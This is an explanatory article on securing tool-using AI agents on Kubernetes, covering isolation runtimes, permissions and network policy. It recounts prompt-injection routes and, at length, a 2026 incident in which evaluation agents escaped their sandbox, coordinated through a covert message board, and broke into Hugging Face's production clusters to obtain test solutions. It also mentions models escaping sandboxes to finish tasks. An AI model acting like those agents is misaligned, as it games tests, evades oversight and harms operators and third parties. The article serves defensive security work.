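# Security controls for tool-using AI agents on container platforms

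## What a container platform does for an agent and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Many companies run agents on a container platform, which is software that places programs on a group of machines, keeps them apart and restarts them when they fail. Kubernetes, the best-known container platform, controls where a program runs, how much of a machine it may use and which parts of the platform it may change. It does not check whether an agent that sends an email, reads a database or connects to an outside server is doing what its operator wanted. The operator has to add further controls for that: stronger isolation of the agent's code, limits on outbound traffic, narrow credentials, a check and a record for every tool call, and saved copies of the system to restore.

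### Agents and tool calls

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition. A tool here is an ordinary program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that runs a shell command, searches the web or sends an email. The model only produces text, and a second program, the agent runtime, does everything else. The runtime passes the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any memory the agent keeps. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list of messages and passes the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the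 runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. If a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, the agent makes one call to a weather service and a second to write the file, using the data the first call returned.

The result of a tool call goes into the same list as the operator's instructions, and the model processes both as text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted material like this. Warnings to the model about suspicious content also go into the list. They work only to the extent that the model follows them, and later text can override them.

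### Containers, pods and Kubernetes

A container is a set of processes that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps apart from the other processes on the same machine. Linux namespaces limit the processes in a container to their own process list, file tree and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the resources those processes can use, and Kubernetes (2026) relies on them to allocate processor time and memory. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. For that reason, some operators run agents inside stronger sandbox runtimes.

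The smallest unit Kubernetes manages is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and a shared network address. Most pods hold a single container. Pods run on machines called nodes, which together form a cluster. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to a central service, the API server. A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of a cluster, often one for each team or application, and is unrelated to the Linux feature of the same name. From here on, "namespace" means the Kubernetes kind.

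An agent's pod typically holds the runtime, the tools and any code that the agent writes and runs. The model usually runs somewhere else, and the runtime reaches it over the network, so the pod almost always needs some outbound traffic.

### Placement, restarts and quotas

When someone submits a pod, the scheduler picks a node with enough free processor time and memory for it. If the node later fails, a controller (a program that keeps the cluster in the state its operators declared) creates a replacement pod, and the scheduler puts that on a healthy node. According to Kubernetes' *Container Restarts*, a pod's default restart policy is "Always", which means the platform restarts a container whenever it stops, whatever the reason.

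The platform's controller keeps an agent available by replacing it when it stops, even if the agent was acting against its operator. The controller builds the replacement from the same template as the original, with the same account, secrets and network access. If a hostile document in the agent's work queue caused the problem, the replacement may read that document again.

Operators can also cap what a container consumes. The kernel slows a container that approaches its processor limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit. These caps are optional, and by default a container can use as much computing power as its node has. A resource quota limits the total resources a whole namespace can use, and it can also limit how many objects of each type the namespace holds. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes quotas as a way to deal with teams that use more than their fair share of a cluster.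 A quota will contain an agent that starts thousands of jobs, but it won't stop one from copying a customer list, because that takes almost no computing power.

### Accounts, permissions and the network

Two default settings, one for identity and one for the network, matter more for agents than anything above. Defaults can change between releases, and the network rules below come from the documentation for Kubernetes 1.36. Version 1.37 came out on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026) and was still current in late November 2026.

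A service account is an identity for a program, as a user account is for a person. Every namespace has one called "default", which a pod uses unless its author names another. The platform then places a token in the pod that proves the account's identity, even if the program doesn't need it (Kubernetes, *Service Accounts*). The token expires after a limited time, and the platform renews it automatically. Any code in the container that can read the token file can present the token to the API server and act as the account. Operators can stop the platform from adding the token, for one pod or for a whole account, by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` (Kubernetes, *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*). If the pod and account settings conflict, the pod's setting applies.

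A token carries only the permissions of its account. On a cluster with role-based access control, the default account can do little more than look up which types of request the API server accepts. The risk comes when an administrator later grants the default account wider rights, because every pod in the namespace that runs under that account gains them, including the agent's pod.

Role-based access control grants such rights. In the scheme described by Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a role lists permitted verbs on types of object, such as "get" and "list" on pods, and a binding gives the role to a user, a group or a service account. Permissions are additive and no rule can deny one, so an administrator who wants to remove a right has to find every binding that grants it. Some default roles also grant more than their names suggest. A holder of the "edit" role cannot change permissions,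 but can read the secrets in a namespace and run pods under any service account there, and so effectively has the rights of all those accounts.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, gives an example of a narrow role for an agent whose only job is to restart a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that keeps a set of identical pods running. The role allows three verbs on Deployments in one namespace: get, list and patch. The agent needs patch because a restart is a small edit to the Deployment. CNCF concludes that the agent could not read secrets, touch other namespaces or delete workloads even if an attacker fully controlled it. This is right for direct requests, but patch also lets the agent edit the template from which the Deployment makes its pods, and so change what those pods run and which secrets they receive. The permission check compares the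 account, the verb and the type of object with a list, but does not examine the content of the edit. An operator who wants to allow only restarts needs a second check that does.

Role-based access control also applies only to requests sent to the API server. When an agent queries a database, pushes code to a repository host or sends mail, its access depends on the receiving service's own accounts and rules.

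The network default is simpler and riskier. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may open connections to any destination until a policy both selects that pod and covers egress, which is traffic leaving it. After that, the pod may open only the connections that a policy permits. A new namespace has no policies, so an agent in it can contact other pods in the cluster and any internet address that the surrounding network allows. A network plug-in enforces the policies, so a policy has no effect on a cluster whose plug-in doesn't support this feature.

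### Why an agent differs from an ordinary service

Operators have accepted these defaults for years, partly because most programs on a cluster are predictable. A service that resizes photographs does what its code specifies, so someone can read the code, list the connections and files the service needs, and block all others.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method fails for agents because there is no fixed program to read. The agent in effect composes a new program for each task. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have access to nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different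 permissions. The operator could wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy for every request, which is secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned. In practice, operators are tempted to grant enough permissions for every task the agent might ever get. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes further difficulties: agents change their software dependencies as they run, hold credentials for several systems at once and use resources unpredictably.

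An attacker can hijack an agent without exploiting a flaw in its code, because an agent is designed to read text and adjust its plan accordingly. A hijacked web server also acts within its permissions, but the attacker needs a flaw in its code to take it over, and developers can close that route by repairing the flaw. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one issue, finds that it depends on a second, and summarises both. This is useful behaviour, but an attack works through the same mechanism. The two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

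Web browsers handle a comparable problem, since any page can load code from strangers. A browser usually has the address each script came from and confines the script accordingly. The origin of text in an agent's context, however, is hard to establish, and Christodorescu and colleagues find that confinement is either missing or depends on the model's own behaviour.

A permitted action may be the attack. According to CNCF, Kubernetes does not distinguish a harmful action by an attacker from the same action by an automated account with too many rights. An email with a bug summary uses the same tool, account and connection as an email with customer records.

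### Three routes to a compromised agent

A compromised agent is one that acts against its operator's intent, whatever the cause.

The most discussed cause is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the cluster, only a way to get text to the agent. CNCF lists issue descriptions, README files, dependency changelogs and build logs as places where attackers can hide such text. In KubeFM's October 2026 interview *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, Andrew Martin, founder of the security consultancy Control Plane, points out that log entries, alerts and even pod names used to be inert data but can now change what an agent does.

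Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Because attackers can keep trying, security engineers also want fixed rules outside the model.

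Attackers can also use malicious code. An agent that installs a software package or a ready-made tool runs whatever code the author included, with access to the agent's files, credentials and network, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in the text an agent reads will not stop a harmful program inside a package. Pirch and colleagues studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users extend with "skills", bundles of instructions that can include programs. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. Marketplaces offered over a million skills by the time Pirch and colleagues wrote, in May, so the known malicious ones are a small fraction. The true fraction could be larger, since this one includes only the skills VirusTotal caught, and it doesn't show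 how many people installed them. A skill can also be used to deceive the model, because the model reads its description.

The last route needs no attacker. An agent may exceed its bounds while pursuing the task its operator gave it, for instance by using another credential it has found when the proper one does not work. CNCF's list of threats includes a legitimate agent that acts wrongly because of ambiguous instructions, unsafe context or excessive permissions. Martin advises operators to assume that an agent will at some point go rogue or be co-opted by another agent. Neither source gives a figure for how often this happens. Even perfect screening for hostile text and packages would leave part of the problem in place.

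All three look alike on the cluster because the requests come from the usual pod, under the usual account, with valid credentials. A limit on what the pod can reach or what its credentials can open works the same way against each, so the operator does not first need to identify which one is under way.

### An invented example: the triage agent

The following invented case recurs throughout to show what each control would change. A software company runs a triage agent to sort incoming bug reports. The agent reads each report, runs code to reproduce the fault and writes a proposed fix to one repository. It also queries a customer database of 50,000 rows to find out whom the fault affects, then emails those customers.

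The agent holds a token from the company's code host for its repository work. The task requires one repository, but the token gives access to 200 and is valid for 90 days because whoever created it chose the broad option. The agent also has a database password and an account on the mail service. The platform saves a snapshot, a copy of the agent's files, at half past each hour. The company has otherwise left Kubernetes at its defaults, so the namespace has no network policy and the pod contains a service account token.

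At 10:00 the agent opens a bug report from an outsider. The report contains a planted instruction to collect customer records, look through whatever the repository token gives access to, and send the findings to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction, and an employee notices at 10:40.

During those forty minutes, none of the platform's mechanisms stops the compromised agent. The database accepts its queries because the password is correct, and role-based access control does not apply because the queries never go to the API server. The code host accepts the token for the 199 repositories that the agent has no reason to open. No network policy selects the pod, so its connection to the outside address succeeds. Processor and memory use stay normal. The container keeps running, so the platform does not restart it. At 10:30 the platform takes its scheduled snapshot, which includes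 half an hour of the compromised agent's work. The last snapshot before the attack was taken at 9:30.

Suppose the employee deletes the pod at once. If a controller manages the pod, a replacement starts from the same template, and the bug report is still in the queue. The old pod's Kubernetes token stops working 60 seconds after the deletion time that the platform records, which already includes a grace period for shutdown, but that token gave access to almost nothing. Deleting the pod doesn't affect the repository token, the database password or the mail account, which belong to other services. If the agent has sent the repository token to the outside address, whoever receives it can open all 200 repositories until the token's 90 days run out or someone at the company revokes it.

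## The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's evaluation agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to try to pass the test. No outsider had planted instructions or malicious code to make them do it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both ran the affected programs on Kubernetes, and both have published accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew that the agents were OpenAI's, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,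 which describes what the agents did and why. They work at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

### The test environment

OpenAI ran the agents on an internal research platform. Each run had its own sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's code. The sandbox included a command shell, Python, a browser and a tool for installing software. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In each task, the agent receives a reported vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack. As proof, it submits a "flag", a piece of data retrieved from the target.

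OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet, and that block worked throughout. Many tasks need extra software, however, so the platform let the agents contact an internal installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software packages from public registries and keeps copies. Every sandbox could therefore reach a server that could itself connect to the internet. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules.

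Many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential. It was meant for downloading packages, but it also let the agents write files. Sharing it made the agents harder to tell apart, because a log that records only the credential shows them all as one user. According to Wijk and colleagues, the service also let agents that were supposed to be isolated see which packages the others were fetching.

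### Warning signs in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it could not open them, and OpenAI had not intended the task to depend on them. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to make the package service fetch external material. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

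Four days later another agent, missing a protein database file, wrote a note to the package service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes from 13 May and began to write their own, using the service as a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

By 26 May the agents had found a flaw that made the service fetch outside addresses, partly by pooling their findings on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload sent changes to Hugging Face's site through the web cache, using six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They set up a small relay program there and sent a web search through it. The cache was a controlled way to get material from the web, but its rules also let the agents publish.

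Around this time an internal OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signals the company missed or did not act on. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model that also had access to the package service. OpenAI attributes most of the later intrusion to an internal research model trained while the message board was in use.

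The first complete takeover of the package service came on 26 June. ExploitGym agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in how the service renewed access tokens and turned the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that ran their commands.

The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning other machines for open network services. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop. Monitoring had detected the activity within about a day of the takeover, but no one cut the agents off, and they kept their administrator access for another eight days.

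### The outage and the rebuild

This phase ended when the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with unauthorised repositories and the add-ons. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request that agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The repairs blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and later attempts to gain administrator rights with newly issued tokens.

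The repairs addressed the flaws the agents had already used, but sandboxes could still contact a complex service that could contact the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at this point, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent opened a public bug tracker on the internet.

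### Back on the internet, 8 to 10 July

After the old method was closed, agents revived the message board the same day by writing their messages as folder names on the package service. Willison reports that the interface they used required no login, so removing the shared credential had no effect on it. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

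Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn this, expecting it to host material about the test. Both companies say more simply that the agents aimed to steal the solutions.

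On 9 July two agents separately gained root access (full control) on the virtual machines that held their sandboxes, breaking the boundary between the agents' code and its host. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out by exploiting another flaw, this time in the package service. The firewall rule worked even against an agent with root access, but it allowed traffic to the vulnerable service. A later section discusses this problem.

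The agents next took over a container outside OpenAI and used it as their base. It ran an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online to run submissions to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark. The application required no authentication. Modal's own isolation held, and the agents got no further into its platform. For storage, they used an account at another service, with login details they had found in a public archive of leaked text.

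On 10 July an agent found 14 still-valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the site and posted them to the message board.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face runs a service that opens the datasets its users upload and shows previews of them. The programs that do this, called workers, ran as pods in the company's production clusters. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that an agent had built to make it return files from its own disk. The files it returned included the credentials stored in the pod's settings. Hugging Face had an allowlist, which blocks all sources not on it, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the list covered remote addresses and not files on the worker itself.

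At 16:07 UTC a second flaw let an agent run its own commands on a worker. Over the following days agents did this on 41 production workers. They controlled the workers partly through a public dataset on Hugging Face that the workers checked for new commands every few seconds.

The agents reached the rest of the system from a single pod, mostly through overly broad permissions. Pods could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides each machine's credentials. Hugging Face blocked this access only after the incident. An agent used the machine's identity to obtain new tokens for other accounts and then root access on a production node. Late in the evening, an agent used a worker's service account to read the secret of a shared connector, part of the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. According to noze, someone had mistakenly placed the connector's account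 in a built-in Kubernetes group with full administrator rights.

The two companies' accounts of the result differ somewhat. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, this one credential gave administrator access to several internal clusters. OpenAI confirms that the agent had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and used it to list the cluster's contents. It also reports that agents created pods in two other connected clusters. At least one of those pods had access to its host's entire file system. According to OpenAI, the agents went from code execution in one pod to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

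One agent, running on the commercial OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards reduced in this test, had much less success. It broke into a different worker through the same flaw and obtained temporary credentials for the node, which let it read information about that node and the worker's pod. The node's permissions were too narrow to list more of the cluster or read its secrets, so Kubernetes denied those requests without anyone having to notice the agent first. But elsewhere an agent had used a node's identity to get tokens for other accounts, so limiting a node's permission to read secrets protects them only if the accounts reachable from that node are limited too.

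On 12 July the agents collected credentials at scale. Secrets stored in the clusters gave them access to databases, the company's internal messaging system, its code repositories and dozens of outside services. They also took a key for signing identity tokens and could use it to make valid tokens of their own. They used another key to connect their outside base to Hugging Face's private network, and noze reports that they reached 181 devices from there. Hugging Face had restricted network access to its source code, but the restriction was no longer effective once a workload inside the boundary held a key to the private network. The agents downloaded four private code repositories.

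The agents also opened a draft change to one of these repositories and triggered its automated build, but no one merged the change and the branch was later deleted. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The agents read customer content in five datasets, all apparently connected with the two hacking benchmarks, according to the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also saw records of searches on the dataset service.

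The company recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July. Several of its monitoring systems raised signals during the attack. According to noze, nobody gave these alerts the urgency they deserved, so they were not correlated in time. A language model that sorts security alerts eventually connected them. The security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, more than two days after the first worker disclosed its files.

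Hugging Face then closed the paths that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. To know which credentials to replace, the company first had to read the data the agents had sent out, most of which they had compressed and scrambled. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Commercial AI models refused to help decode the rest because the material looked like an attack, so the investigators ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

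### Detection and containment at OpenAI

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 13 July the agents had also broken into OpenAI's package service again, through another unknown flaw, and stolen the key that the service uses to sign administrator tokens. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft of the key. Anyone who has such a key can create new administrator credentials, so the key must be replaced to shut them out, even if their rogue accounts are deleted.

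On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the signing key and related code, which the earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. Like the earlier agents, they made themselves administrators. At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving the service's identities, and this time the alert led to a shutdown, five and a half hours later.

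Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened in that interval. At 14:43 UTC agents used credentials taken from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The credentials gave access to far more than any one job could need. At 15:59 agents broke out of a container and gained root access on its node through a publicly known flaw in the shared Linux kernel. They then gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster, helped by service accounts that Willison describes as over-permissioned. At 17:34 one of the agents solved its assigned task by the intended method. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

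The connection with Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The company answered that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems.

That day OpenAI deleted six pods and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards. It blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and at first denied all outbound traffic from the research platform's workloads. It then removed the package service from the platform. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion.

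In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data that the agents had stored in the links of a public link-shortening site. The links were still online over two months after the attack, and some contained Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face said it had not known about this particular list of links but had revoked the keys in July. The keys therefore no longer worked, but the stored data still revealed details of the company's internal systems.

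### How unusual the test was

OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' agents normally have: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. In its own preliminary experiments, using a test it designed after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard setup of Codex, its coding agent, could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the research setup. Even a rate that low matters when thousands of agents run at once.

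The task was also to attack software, which most agents are not asked to do. This difference explains less than it might seem to, because the agent that tried to break through the package service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that started the exchange of notes was trying to get a protein file.

Those two tasks, like many in ExploitGym, gave the agent no legitimate way to finish. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in many attempts. Some of the 198 may be solvable, but they make up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer. An ordinary agent can also run into a dead link or a missing file, but it will usually have less time to look for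 a workaround and fewer other agents to help.

For these reasons, the incident is weak evidence about how often a deployed agent would behave like this. It is better evidence about what happens when one does, because Hugging Face's clusters were in normal production use and no one had relaxed their protections for a test. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

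Most of what is known comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the team's report, and the team did not set out to verify OpenAI's account. *Swarm traces* provides further support with links it collected from public sources. Hugging Face confirmed that the contents of those links match what it found in its own investigation.

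## Separating the agent's code from the host

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a container through a flaw in the Linux kernel that the container shared with its host machine. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent's code its own kernel. The two usual ways are gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program, and a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

### What happens to a system call

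A program must send a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data. For example, a script written by the agent makes a system call when it opens a file.

When a program in an ordinary container tries to open a file, its system call goes straight to the host's kernel, which checks what the container may see and then opens the file or refuses. Linux has over 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them might let a program take control of the kernel. The kernel also keeps containers apart, so that separation would then fail too. According to Superuser, an online magazine about open infrastructure, an attacker who gets this far can move across the cluster and compromise the software that controls it.

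Operators can reduce the host's exposure with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls before the kernel runs them. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), which recommends a stricter filter for agents. The check takes nanoseconds. But the agent's code still needs many of the remaining calls, and a kernel flaw in handling any of them would still expose the host.

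gVisor intercepts the script's call and passes it to its own kernel, the Sentry, which runs as a normal process on the host. The Sentry contains its own version of the Linux system calls and answers the script itself. It still needs the host's kernel for some things, such as memory or the contents of a disk, but it uses a much shorter list of calls to get them. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw in something the Sentry may use.

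In a microVM, system calls from the agent's code go to a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, provides the guest kernel with virtual disk and network devices. Kata Containers is a runtime that lets Kubernetes start each pod in its own virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel controls that virtual machine, but needs another flaw, in the virtual devices or the host's virtualisation code, to escape it.

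Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Kata, demonstrated the difference with harmful code that an AI model had generated after a prompt injection. The code broke out of an ordinary container and read the cluster's secrets, but it stayed inside a Kata virtual machine. One attack chosen by a vendor illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often the stronger runtimes fail. Anthropic, which has longer experience with them, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself. Anthropic has also seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the boundary matters even without an attacker.

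### The cost in time

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compare start-up times for several kinds of isolation. Sandlock is their own tool, which confines a single process.

| Method | Kernel that handles the script's system calls | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (Docker) | The host's | 300 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, with limited help from the host's | 200 ms |
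| Firecracker microVM | A guest kernel | 100 ms |
| Sandlock | The host's, under extra rules | 6 ms |

Wang and Zheng describe tests of only Docker and Sandlock, so the middle two figures are rougher. The table also doesn't show that a virtual machine makes a pod start faster. Docker spends much of its startup time preparing the image and the container's separate view of the system, and a Kubernetes pod needs similar preparation under any runtime. Kata adds the virtual machine's boot time, as Red Hat notes. The Kubernetes project puts the overhead of starting any new pod at about a second. For an agent that has to respond quickly, having a pod already running therefore matters more than the choice of runtime.

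How much isolation slows running code depends on the work. gVisor adds a step to each system call, so a long calculation loses little speed, while a build that opens thousands of small files loses more. Some build tools also depend on details of Linux that gVisor may not reproduce. gVisor (2026) reports that compatibility has grown significantly in the last few years, and demonstrates this with a system of three agents whose components, including web browsing, each run in a sandbox. A microVM avoids most compatibility problems because it runs real Linux, but every guest kernel uses memory, and the machine must support hardware virtualisation. Operators should time their own builds under both before choosing.

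### Confining a single command

An agent can run dozens of short commands a minute, so starting a new pod for each one would be slow. Sandlock can instead confine each command separately, without administrator rights or a container image.

Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules about which folders the command may read or write and which network ports it may use. A seccomp filter refuses other dangerous system calls. Some decisions, such as whether the command may connect to a particular address, have to wait until it is running. For these, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. For a connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the command can't substitute another address after the check.

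On Wang and Zheng's test machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Sending network messages through Sandlock's supervisor raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, a small delay compared with a language model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. In ten checks, Sandlock allowed or refused each action as its policy required, but passing these checks is easier than withstanding an attacker who is looking for a way around the rules.

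With a tool like Sandlock, an operator can give the steps of one task different rights. For example, one command can read customer records without network access and pass a result to a second command that has network access but can't open the records. The operator still has to divide the task sensibly, because Sandlock doesn't check what the first command passes on. A program that starts commands through Sandlock can also tighten the rules midway, for example by cutting off network access when installation ends and the tests begin.

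All of this relies on the host's kernel working correctly. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share. An operator could also run Sandlock inside a Kata virtual machine if the guest kernel is Linux 6.12 or later. The virtual machine would protect the host, and Sandlock would protect the agent's commands and files from each other.

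### The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project

Kubernetes has long been good at running many identical copies of a program, but an agent is usually a single long-running program that has its own files and sits idle for much of the day. In November 2025 Google launched Agent Sandbox, an official Kubernetes subproject for such programs, and described its purpose in *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025).

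The project adds several object types to a cluster. A Sandbox describes one pod with a stable name and optional storage that survives restarts. A SandboxTemplate holds settings that many sandboxes share. A SandboxWarmPool uses a template to start sandboxes in advance. A program that needs a sandbox creates a SandboxClaim and receives one from the pool, which then starts a replacement. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster this way, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

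Agent Sandbox creates and manages pods but leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*. Red Hat warns that it does not provide a hardened security boundary by itself. The operator selects the runtime with the `runtimeClassName` setting. The simplest example in the project's documentation names only a container image, so on most clusters it would produce an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. In AWS Labs' version for Amazon's cloud, the standard option is the ordinary runtime, and gVisor requires machines with extra software installed.

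According to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*, GKE rejects a sandbox unless it uses gVisor, runs as a non-root user and doesn't automatically receive a service account token. On other clusters, operators can get similar protection by installing an optional admission policy, a set of rules that the API server applies before it accepts an object. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* contains the same three requirements and several more, including limits on processor time and memory. It checks every container in the pod, even those that run only briefly at start-up, because a dangerous setting in any of them would undermine the rest.

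This policy accepts only gVisor, so a company that uses Kata has to edit it. It checks only Sandbox objects, so an account that can create ordinary pods can bypass it. When the policy rejects a sandbox that a program requested through a claim, the refusal appears in the controller's logs, where the template's author may not think to look.

### Settings that undo the isolation

A few pod settings give a container direct access to the host, and the admission policy forbids them. The most dangerous, `privileged`, gives a program in an ordinary container access to the host's devices and removes almost all other restrictions. Its effect under gVisor or Kata depends on their configuration, but an agent's code rarely needs it.

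A host mount makes a folder on the machine visible inside the pod, and can be added by mistake. Giving the pod a second kernel doesn't protect the folder, because the runtime is configured to pass reads and writes through to the host. If the folder contains the machine's credentials or the control socket of its container software, a compromised agent may be able to take over the host without exploiting any flaw. Sharing the host's network is similarly risky because it lets the pod reach services meant only for the machine, including the cloud provider's metadata service. At Hugging Face, agents obtained credentials from that service.

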